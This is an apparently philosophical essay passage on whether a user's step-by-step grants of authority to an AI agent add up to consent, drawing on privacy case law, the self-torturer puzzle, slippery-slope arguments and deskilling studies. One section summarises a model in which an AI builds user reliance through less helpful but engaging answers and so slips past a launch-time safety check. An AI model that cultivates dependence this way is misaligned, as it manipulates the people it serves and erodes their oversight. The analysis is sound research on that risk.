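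The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Because users had to turn it on, the government argued that Chatrie had shared his movements voluntarily. It also argued that two hours of data was in any case too little to count as a search. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 against the government. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

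Kagan looked at how Google had gotten users to opt in. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, often warning Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt didn't explain how often Google would record their location, how precise the record would be or how the government might get it. The service then kept running until users stopped it, even if they deleted the app they had used to turn it on. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had argued in a brief that permission screens during app setup are a bad way to judge how much privacy people want.

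Kagan also argued that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some opt-in, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry. If each opt-in removed constitutional protection from the data it covered, people would lose that protection just by using their phones normally. She therefore rejected the government's "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach.

This part of *Chatrie* helps Ana most. It supports the claim that agreeing to many small opt-ins, each for convenience, doesn't mean giving up everything they expose. It also supports looking at what the prompts disclosed, and none of Ana's eight requests mentioned that the agent could take a job from a stranger and finish it without her.

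The Court's answer on the amount of data supports a threshold much less. Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never applied only once an intrusion "goes too far". In the Court's leading wiretap case, police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation, and that was a search. A grace period would also be hard to apply. If the limit were six hours, police might ask for a whole morning of data, skip half an hour and then ask for the whole afternoon. This is close to Kerr's objection, and the ruling takes the form Kerr had recommended. Getting this kind of location data is now a search, however little the police take.

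*Chatrie* therefore doesn't support the claim that Ana's consent ran out at grant 7, when the agent's share passed half of her decisions. If her case followed the same pattern, the agent would need proper consent for the first decision of a given kind, and the fifty-first would have no special importance. The small-job chain is a better basis for her complaint because it concerns what the grants make possible together and doesn't depend on a threshold.

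The Court still took the total into account, though. Kagan stressed that police could choose their two hours from a record of everywhere a user had been. Looking at only a small part of the record did little to reduce the power to look at any part. Accumulated authority raises the same concern, because an agent that has run one small job alone may run the next fifty.

Alito, who had distinguished long from short tracking in *Jones*, dissented. He argued that two hours was surely too short to produce a comprehensive record like the one in *Carpenter*, and that the search had centred on a public place. He also thought that Chatrie had a real choice about using Location History, because most people with Google accounts don't use it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined these parts of his opinion and wrote separately that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice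 Clarence Thomas joined only the part in which Alito argued that the Court shouldn't have taken the case.

Alito, writing only for himself, added that the majority had drawn an arbitrary line of its own. Bank records can reveal a person's religion and visits to a psychiatrist, yet police can still get them without a Fourth Amendment warrant. He noted that one company may now run a customer's phone plan, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data. His argument is a fair objection to a rule that protects only location data, but it can also support protecting more kinds of data.

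On voluntariness, the dissent fits Ana's case better than the majority opinion. Kagan relied on smartphones being close to indispensable, but plenty of translators still choose their own subcontractors, and nothing in the example suggests that Ana's business would have failed if she had done so too. Because she could easily have said no, her claim has to rest on what she didn't know about the combination.

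### How authority differs from data

The surveillance cases concern what the state may do without a warrant. The Court held that letting Google keep a record of Chatrie's movements didn't give the police free access to it. It didn't hold that his agreement with Google was invalid, or that Google had wronged him by making the record. Ana's complaint is about the agent she did give permission to, acting on her behalf and within the words of each grant, so a ruling about outsiders helps her only indirectly.

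Gorsuch's reasoning is easier to apply to Ana. He would have treated the location record as Chatrie's property and compared it to car keys that a driver hands to a valet. The valet may do certain things with the car, but it still belongs to the driver. Purpose limitation, which lets people use what they receive only for the purpose for which they received it, rests on a similar idea. By this reasoning, Ana's authority over her business remains hers, and the agent holds parts of it for particular tasks. This doesn't determine whether running a whole job is one of those tasks, since she agreed to each part of it.

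Authority is also easier to take back than information. If Ana cancels grant 8 this afternoon, the agent can no longer choose subcontractors. A woman whose visits have revealed her pregnancy to a company can't erase that information by switching off an app, although she can stop the company from learning more. This weakens the case for asking Ana about every combination in advance, because she can correct some mistakes after she notices them. But cancelling a grant doesn't recall an email or undo a contract, and the agent has already read her messages and bills, so she has given away information as well as authority.

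Being able to switch a service off doesn't settle what a person agreed to while it was on. When the Court heard *Chatrie* in April, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that a user who didn't want tracking could just "flip that off", according to the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data* (2026). He later joined Kagan's opinion, under which Chatrie kept his expectation of privacy even though he had left the service running.

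Data and authority also combine differently. Someone can combine a person's data by drawing an inference from them, perhaps years later and with a method that didn't exist when she disclosed them, and she may never find out. Permissions combine when an agent acts on several of them in turn, as in the small-job chain, and the results are often visible in an invoice or an angry client. The results can also come sooner, because the agent can commit Ana's money the same afternoon, while an inference does no damage of this kind until somebody uses it.

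For the same reason, a person can foresee what combined authority will allow better than what combined data will reveal. Nobody can list everything a company might one day infer from a shopping history. But someone who reads Ana's eight grants side by side can work out that four of them let the agent run a small job, and describe that power to her in a sentence. She could then accept it, refuse it or ask to see each new client first. New tools and better models make the forecast less reliable but still useful.

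Solove's reason for giving up on consent only partly applies to Ana. An ordinary person doesn't know most of the thousands of organizations that hold data about her, and none of them can ask her about the total. Ana has one agent and eight grants, and the company that runs the agent can see them all. She would be more like Solove's student if she used agents from a dozen companies, each of which asked for a reasonable amount of authority without knowing what she had granted the others.

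## The view that reasonable steps can lead to a total nobody would choose

Ana might have ended the year with an arrangement she would have refused in January even if, before each grant, the agent had explained what the new permission would allow in combination with the old ones, and she had understood every time. A puzzle about an electric dial shows how this can happen even to someone careful and well informed.

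### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a medical device that runs an electric current through its wearer's body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The wearer, whom Quinn calls the self-torturer, starts at 0. Each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he may never move back down.

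The current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he can't feel the difference, so each week he has good reason to take $10,000 for a change he won't notice. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the high ones are agonizing. If he reaches the highest setting, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

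The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) writes his preferences as a loop, where "<" means that he likes the setting on the right better:

setting 0 < setting 1 < … < setting 999 < setting 1,000 < setting 0

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The self-torturer's preferences are not transitive, although each one seems ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most wouldn't live in agony for any sum. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint in a book of Quinn's essays, compares him to people who like to eat but also care about their appearance, because one more bite never makes a visible difference but a great many bites do.

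The self-torturer isn't ignorant of anything important, and Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes Quinn as saying that he doesn't lack the will-power to stop. This is a problem for the view that consent to every step covers the total. The best version of that view requires each consent to take account of everything already in force, and the self-torturer meets that requirement every week. If he reaches 1,000, the view implies that he has consented to agony. On Hodges's account, where consent is relative to an alternative, he agreed to setting 1,000 rather than 999 but never to 1,000 rather than 0. Quinn's puzzle is about rationality and doesn't settle which answer is right, but it does show that a person can understand every step and still reach a total he would never have picked.

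### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Philosophers widely agree on roughly what the self-torturer should do. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) describes the sensible course as advancing a few times and stopping before the pain gets too bad. They disagree about why this is rational when one more step always looks better.

Quinn answers that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar view with what he calls a no-regret condition. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at 25. When he gets there, he would rather go on to 26. But if that preference is enough to make him drop the plan, he will have the same reason to go on at every later setting until he reaches 1,000, where he will regret it. He should therefore stop at 25.

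Ana could have done this in January by deciding that the agent would make at most 40 of her 100 weekly decisions. The first five grants come to 39, so they fit. Grant 6 would raise the total to 47, so she would refuse it, however tedious she finds quoting for small jobs. This helps because she thinks about the total once, when nobody is offering her a particular convenience. Software could enforce the limit, or she could enforce it herself by promising a friend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes people doing to keep to a savings plan. The same entry credits Nozick with another method, which is to treat the next step as a symbol of all the steps after it and refuse it for that reason.

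In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a plan isn't necessary. If the self-torturer planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, he is $10,000 richer and can't feel the difference, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Bratman's argument assumes that once past 25 he won't stop at all. But a rational person has a good reason to stop before the agony starts, with or without a plan. Likewise, if Ana lets the agent reach 47 decisions and then stops, she has broken her plan but may be no worse off.

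Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that the self-torturer can't tell at the start where the good stopping points are. He can sample every setting, but he hasn't lived for months with the pain or the money. In January Ana didn't know what it would be like to have an agent doing a third of her work, so her limit of 40 was largely a guess. She ought to be able to revise it as she learns more, and Budolfson thinks Bratman's condition may allow that. The danger is that she will revise it whenever an attractive grant comes along. A fair test is whether she is revising it because of something she has learned about how the agent works out.

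### Stopping without a fixed point

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Finishing a book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary. On any given Sunday afternoon, the writer can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. But if she reasons this way every time, she will never finish it.

They argue that a vague project creates one requirement and many permissions. The writer must do enough work over the whole period, but may work on the book at a given moment even when doing something else would be better if that moment were considered on its own. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living without much pain. He may therefore refuse the $10,000 at any setting within a range, and he must refuse it at one of them. On this view, a series of choices can be irrational even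 though no single choice in it is.

Ana plausibly has a vague project too, that of running her own business, knowing her clients and deciding what work to take. No single grant ends that project. She may turn down grant 5 to protect it, even though renewing subscriptions is dull and the agent does it well. If this is right, all eight grants can be reasonable even though the series is a mistake, so critics of the step-by-step view don't have to find one that Ana should have refused.

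The solution offers little help with deciding when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think people usually manage without a rule, as when someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web and gets back to work in time. But many people don't get back in time, and Ana, unlike someone writing a memo, has no deadline.

Other philosophers doubt that vagueness causes the problem. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the wish to avoid pain is graded rather than vague, because less pain is always better and there is no vague threshold at which it becomes acceptable. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the argument with the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. Elson argues that the self-torturer, like the heap, doesn't require a new theory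 of rational choice.

Chrisoula Andreou offers another way to stop without a plan. As Budolfson explains it, Andreou accepts that the self-torturer's preferences form a loop and may be rational, but adds that people also sort outcomes into categories, such as fantastic and terrible. On this view, a rational person must not end up with a terrible outcome when a fantastic one is available. He therefore has to stop within the fantastic range, even though he will always prefer the next setting there.

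This suggests that Ana would do better to ask whether her working life is now good, tolerable or bad than whether to add one more grant. That question is easier to answer than whether 54 decisions are better than 47, and it directly concerns the total.

Andreou has also applied the puzzle to environmental damage, where each act has a negligible effect. Even a group that agrees on everything can ruin its surroundings through a series of such acts. By the same reasoning, people can hand over too much authority even without a conflict of interest. The company behind Ana's agent might want exactly what she wants, and she could still end up giving the agent more authority in total than she would choose.

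### Whether some step must have been a mistake

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think that Quinn's argument goes wrong earlier, and that standard theories of rational choice can handle the case. The basic idea is simple arithmetic. Let V(n) be how good setting n is for the self-torturer, counting both money and pain. The change from start to finish is the sum of the changes at each step:

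V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)]

If he is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, the left side is negative. Then at least one term on the right must be negative too, so at least one step made him worse off.

An invented example shows where this might happen. Suppose a man is paid to accept more pain at each step, and the added pain lowers his well-being by 6 units each time. The payments matter less to him as he gets richer, so the nth payment raises his well-being by 10 − 0.01n units.

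| Step | Value of payment | Cost of pain | Net effect of step | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.99 | 6 | +3.99 | 3.99 |
| 200 | 8.00 | 6 | +2.00 | 599 |
| 400 | 6.00 | 6 | 0 | 798 |
| 401 | 5.99 | 6 | −0.01 | 797.99 |
| 799 | 2.01 | 6 | −3.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | −6.00 | −1,005 |

He should stop at about 400. By 799 he has lost everything he gained, and after that he would have been better off never starting. Budolfson compares this reasoning to how economists set a pollution tax, which aims to stop pollution at the point where one more unit would do society more harm than good.

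The obvious reply is that a step the self-torturer can't feel doesn't harm him by 6 units or any other amount. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer with a modified experiment, which Tenenbaum and Raffman describe. During a trial period, he tries the settings in different orders and describes each one in words. For example, he might choose "moderately painful" over "slightly painful" in 3.7% of trials at one setting and 4% at the next. He can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts more.

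Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about which words he would use on other occasions. They also object that the solution doesn't cover risks. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 27 years then has about an 86% chance of getting it. Every cigarette is the same bet, so if the pleasure is worth the risk once, standard theory implies it is worth the risk every time. Yet a person who smokes a few and then quits seems sensible.

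Ana's grants carry risks of this kind. Suppose each decision the agent makes has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing her an important client. With all eight grants in force, it makes 3,200 decisions in a 50-week year, and the chance of at least one such loss is about 27%. No grant adds more than six percentage points to that figure. She could reasonably accept each increase and still find a 27% chance too high.

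Budolfson raises a further difficulty for the standard theory. Suppose the self-torturer starts at the best setting, 400 in the table, and gets a single offer to move to 401. He knows that this would leave him slightly worse off overall, but the loss is tiny and $10,000 is a lot of money, so accepting seems reasonable. If it is reasonable, the original puzzle comes back.

The claim that some step must matter is easier to accept in Ana's case, because she made eight grants rather than a thousand. In the small-job chain, the step that mattered was grant 8, which completed the chain. But no single step stands out in the general rise to 64 decisions. Grant 7 took the agent past half, but moving from 47 to 54 matters about as much as moving from 39 to 47.

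Budolfson's practical advice is to continue until it is clear that the best point has passed, and then stop. This is risky for the self-torturer, who can't return to a lower setting. It suits Ana better, provided she can tell when she has passed that point. But grant 2 lets the agent choose which emails she sees, so a client's complaint might not reach her. It would help her to keep a source of evidence that the agent doesn't control.

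### How one grant makes the next more likely

The self-torturer gets the same offer every week, and accepting it doesn't make the next one more tempting, but Ana's grants affect each other. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes many ways one decision can make a later one more likely. The paper is about legislators, judges and voters, but several of these mechanisms also apply to a single person with an AI agent.

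An early step can make a later one easier. Ana may have spent an evening connecting the agent to her mailbox and her bank, but giving it more authority through those connections then takes only a click. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, part of a serialized version of the article, advises decision-makers to consider how a proposal would make later steps easier or harder.

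Volokh also discusses people with "multi-peaked" preferences, who like either extreme better than the middle. After grant 6, the agent can quote a price, but a client who accepts it has to wait for Ana. Ana might prefer to do both jobs herself or hand over both. Grant 6 leaves her between the two, and grant 7 is the easiest way to change that.

A halfway position may also be too much work to maintain, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* explains. Suppose Ana lets the agent draft quotes but checks each one before it goes out. That is a sensible compromise, but it leaves her with eight checks a week. If she stops, it may be because checking is a nuisance, not because she has decided the agent no longer needs it.

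Finally, people may take a rule's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, they may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Ana let the agent answer routine email, so she comes to think it is acceptable for software to write to her clients. Letting it quote prices then seems acceptable for the same reason, though she has never considered whether software should make offers that bind her business.

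If the agent has answered 600 emails well, Ana has evidence that it handles email reliably, and a change in her attitude towards trusting it with more may be reasonable. It would be a mistake to treat her earlier permission as evidence that the agent can be trusted. Volokh's examples come from law, and they don't show how strongly earlier permissions affect the attitudes of people who use AI agents.

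Still, these mechanisms strengthen the case for a stopping point. Tenenbaum and Raffman can say that a rational person will stop in time without one because they assume that the self-torturer's preferences stay the same. If each grant makes the next one easier to make or changes what seems normal, then by November Ana may not want to stop where she would have in January.

A stopping point can also make the early grants safer to accept. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes people who support a modest proposal in principle but oppose it for fear of what it will lead to. Ana could likewise refuse to let an agent book her meetings because she doesn't want it running her business. Volokh suggests that constitutions can help, since voters can accept a first step more safely if the constitution rules out a later one. A limit that Ana trusts would similarly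 make it safer for her to let the agent book meetings.

### Kahn's railway

Small choices can also remove an option that people would have liked to keep. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. The passenger railway was the one reliable way in and out of Ithaca, New York, in all weather. In good weather, many people preferred to drive, fly or take a bus. Each of those trips was sensible and made almost no difference to the railway, but together they left it with too few passengers to cover its costs, and the service ended. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose it, and they might have been willing to pay something to keep it.

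Kahn's example fits organizations better than the self-torturer does, because there were many travellers and none could have saved the railway alone. Suppose a company has ten departments that send their invoices to a central accounts office for approval. One by one, seven managers let an AI agent approve their invoices instead. The office no longer has enough work and closes, so the other three departments have to use the agent too. The company now has nobody who can check an invoice, though each of the seven managers agreed only to let the agent approve one department's invoices.

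### Where Ana's case differs

The self-torturer knows from the start that a thousand offers are coming, but in January Ana didn't know there would be eight grants. In this respect she is closer to what Tenenbaum and Raffman call the amnesiac self-torturer, who doesn't remember the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more. He ends up in the same agony, but he doesn't seem irrational, because at each step he did the best he could with what he knew. Ana isn't quite in his position, because she remembered her earlier grants, but she couldn't plan for offers she didn't foresee. The puzzle therefore gives little reason to call her foolish, though by November, after seven grants, she had more reason to expect another.

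Ana can also usually go back, which the self-torturer can't. This makes a bad stopping point much less serious, but she may still get stuck there. If she prefers eight grants to seven, she won't withdraw the eighth, and withdrawing any other single grant may look just as unattractive, because each saves her time. She might therefore stay at 64 decisions while preferring, on the whole, to be back at zero. To get out, she would have to consider several grants together, as she would have had to do to avoid the problem.

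The largest difference is that Quinn stipulates that the high settings are agonizing, while the total may be good for Ana. She may spend the time she saves on translating novels, which she has wanted to do for years. Then she would prefer eight grants both to seven and to none, so her preferences would not form a loop. She would click "allow" eight times either way, so her clicks don't show whether she would choose the total.

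## The view that consent depends on being able to take authority back

If Ana's clicks can't show whether she would choose to hand over the total authority, what she can do about it now may be a better guide to her consent than how she got there. On this view, accumulated authority is legitimate as long as the principal can see what the agent does, object to it and take the authority back. Ana renews her consent by leaving the arrangement in place. If she can no longer end it, her consent ends too, even if she understood and welcomed every grant.

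This view reverses some earlier verdicts. Ana consents if she can take authority back, even if she drifted into handing over most of her business without thinking about the total. If she can't, she doesn't consent, even if she planned the handover from January.

### Dynamic consent and non-domination

Medical researchers met a similar problem with biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for studies that may begin years later, so donors can't agree to each study in advance. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) objected that consent was still static and paper-based, and proposed a personal digital interface through which researchers and participants stay in touch. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes a broader sense of the term, in which participants choose how much to take part and can change their decisions in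 real time. According to *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data Using a Digital System*, the software does this by binding each patient's choices to the data, so that a change of preference stops any further sharing.

Dynamic consent is meant to involve participants in more than signing a form. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, a study of an Australian health programme, describes it as encouraging people to take a more active role. A participant who never logs in is no better off than one who signed a paper form. If most participants never change a setting, they may be content or they may have forgotten that the settings exist. The same doubt applies to Ana, and how often users interrupt their agents would have to be measured.

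Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers a reason to care about the ability to withdraw even if nobody uses it. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to another's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. By the same reasoning, Ana wouldn't be free if she couldn't overrule her agent, however well it served her, but an agent with wide authority doesn't threaten her freedom if she can check it. Whether software can dominate anyone is debatable, but the company behind the agent can change the model, the price or the default settings, and Ana is at its mercy if she can't leave.

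But a person who can leave an arrangement hasn't necessarily agreed to it. David Hume argued in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He said that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by failing to jump overboard. Similarly, if a company switched on a ninth grant without asking Ana, it would lack her consent, however easily she could switch the grant off. The ability to take authority back therefore works better as a condition for consent to continue than as a substitute for asking in the first place. Ana agreed to each of her eight grants, so her arrangement at least began properly.

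### Legal, technical and practical reversibility

Hume also doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has a free choice to leave his country. The law may let him go, but he has no means of living anywhere else. In the same way, Ana may be legally free to take authority back but unable to do so in practice, so it helps to separate what the law, the software and her circumstances allow.

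A grant of authority is legally reversible if the person who made it has the right to revoke it. None of Ana's grants binds her for a fixed term, so she may cancel any of them today. A company that has signed a three-year contract for an agent to process its invoices has less freedom to cancel.

A grant of authority is technically reversible if revoking it also deletes copies, stops sub-agents and undoes actions already taken. Ana's agent might send a client's birth certificate to a subcontractor, whose agent stores a copy and passes the text to another service. Cancelling grant 8 afterwards won't delete those copies. Dynamic consent has the same limit, because a donor who withdraws can stop future sharing but can't recall data from a finished study.

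Ana may not even know what there is to undo. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for challenging and repairing what went wrong. Agents make all of these harder to provide. The person may see only the final output of a long chain of steps, another company may hold the logs, and the agent may act faster than anyone can review its actions.

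Practical reversibility means that Ana could manage without the agent. If each of the 64 decisions took her six minutes, making them all herself would take 6.4 hours a week, which she may now spend translating novels. She would also have to deal with clients she has never written to, and she might have become worse at the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the delegated skill. If that is right, Ana could find the total hard to reverse even if each step was easy to reverse when she took it.

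### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

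Before the doctors began using the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study has serious weaknesses, many of which its authors acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed in the second period, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if some of those rates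 had been high by chance. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which a change in patients or workload would help to explain.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes the result as a "signal", a rating for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding. Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

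A larger study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but their patients in the last phase were older, and the gain disappeared after adjustment.

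The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, Ana would do worse on the occasional day when her agent was down but would soon recover if she gave it up. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

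### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The experiments used random assignment, which removes some of the doubts about the colonoscopy studies. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants could use a chatbot that already had the answers. After several problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

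| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment tested participants before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

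How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups weren't randomly assigned. Still, the result fits the conclusion of *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) that loss of skill depends on how people use AI, not only on whether they have it.

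These experiments show that short-term help can lower effort and performance immediately afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence about the loss of an established skill. Participants used the AI for minutes and were tested immediately, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The people with AI had also practised less that day. Liu and colleagues say nobody knows whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow with daily use.

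Ana's position is closer to that of some accountants in a 2018 study, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* After relying on a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade, they lost it and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This evidence comes from a single group without random assignment, but it shows that people can lose the practical ability to take a task back after long use.

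### How an adviser can gain influence without a new grant

An AI can become hard to do without even if it has no authority to act. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't work out the route alone, even though he was always free to ignore the instructions.

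Oberman's mathematical model represents this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, she does what the AI recommends with probability ε and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Her reliance then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The AI's reward is her approval, which rises with ε because people who rely on an adviser question it less. The AI can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful but more engaging one that does. The engaging answer gets less approval now but a little more in every later round.

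In Oberman's example, an engaging message costs 0.1 units of approval. Starting from no reliance, it adds 0.01 units to each later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, an engaging first message therefore earns back

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the cost, so the best policy is simply to answer. With a sixteenth round, the return is 0.102, and building reliance is the better policy.

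When the relationship has no fixed end, the best policy depends on how much later rewards count. With the same figures, if each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the best policy never builds reliance. At 95%, it builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice 47% of the time. At 99%, it builds reliance for 229 rounds, until the person follows the advice 90% of the time.

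A safety check at launch doesn't prevent this. Suppose a company certifies that ε is small and that no answer can shift the person's behaviour by more than ε. Later answers will always pass the second test, because the permitted shift grows with ε. An answer can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each answer changes her behaviour would miss it. Oberman proves that a limit certified only at launch, without regard to how much the future counts, cannot guarantee that the loss of control will be less than total.

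A cap on ε that stays in force throughout limits the control she loses from then on. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither measure reverses what the advice has already changed.

The result depends on the AI's reward. If training rewards each answer separately, later rounds don't count, and the model predicts that the AI will just answer. The model also assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done herself, and that she either follows a recommendation or acts as she would have without it. Real people often use advice to form their own plans. Oberman also holds her goals and unaided abilities fixed, and notes that neither a cap nor a memory wipe would limit a loss of skill. The model shows how influence could get past a one-time check, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real users.

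### The reply that people have always relied on skills they lack

Most people can't repair their own cars, and Ana may be unable to do her own taxes, but nobody concludes that she hasn't consented to what her mechanic or accountant does for her. In a letter about the Polish study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may be reallocating their skills, practising less of what the tool does reliably and attending more to other parts of the work, much as people did with calculators and autopilot. In their view, this is unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

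*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates both sides of the trade-off with a model of an organization that uses software to check its work. With a weaker tool, the organization catches 86.8% of errors while the tool works and 75% when it first fails. With a better tool, the organization catches 99.3%, but its staff stop practising, so they catch only 21.5% when the tool first fails. Even if the staff never regained their skill, the better tool would catch more errors overall unless it was out of service more than about 19% of the time. An organization could sensibly accept that loss of skill, unless missing an error during a failure would be disastrous.

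The reply shows that practical reversibility doesn't require people to be able to do the work themselves. Ana can leave a bad accountant because she can hire another, and a human assistant or a rival agent could take over her small jobs. But alternatives must still exist, and the company whose accounts office had closed had none. Ana must also be able to tell when the work is bad. A driver notices when directions lead to the wrong house, but Ana may never hear about a good client her agent turned away.

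AI may weaken that judgement more than earlier tools did. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers did a coding task with an unfamiliar library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, while the others averaged 67%. Scientific American reports that the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The trial tested how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experts lose the ability to judge work they already understand.

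It is also hard to say, on this view, when consent ends. Skill fades gradually, so there is no day on which Ana stops consenting. Its defenders can treat reversibility as a matter of degree and demand more of it where the stakes are higher, but that makes the view harder to apply.

Better studies could settle much of this disagreement. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as people making worse decisions without an aid than they would have made if they had never had it. Testing for this requires a comparison group that never uses the AI, because people's skills change over time anyway. The study would need to last for months, test people again after they stopped using AI, and measure whether they could both do good work and recognize bad work.

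A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, has some of these features. Junior and expert lawyers draft parts of patents and critique existing drafts, with and without AI, and repeat the tasks three months later. If long-term users could still spot a bad draft and soon regained their old standard, the reply would be largely right, and Ana's power to withdraw would give her substantial protection. It would protect her much less if they missed the errors and recovered slowly.

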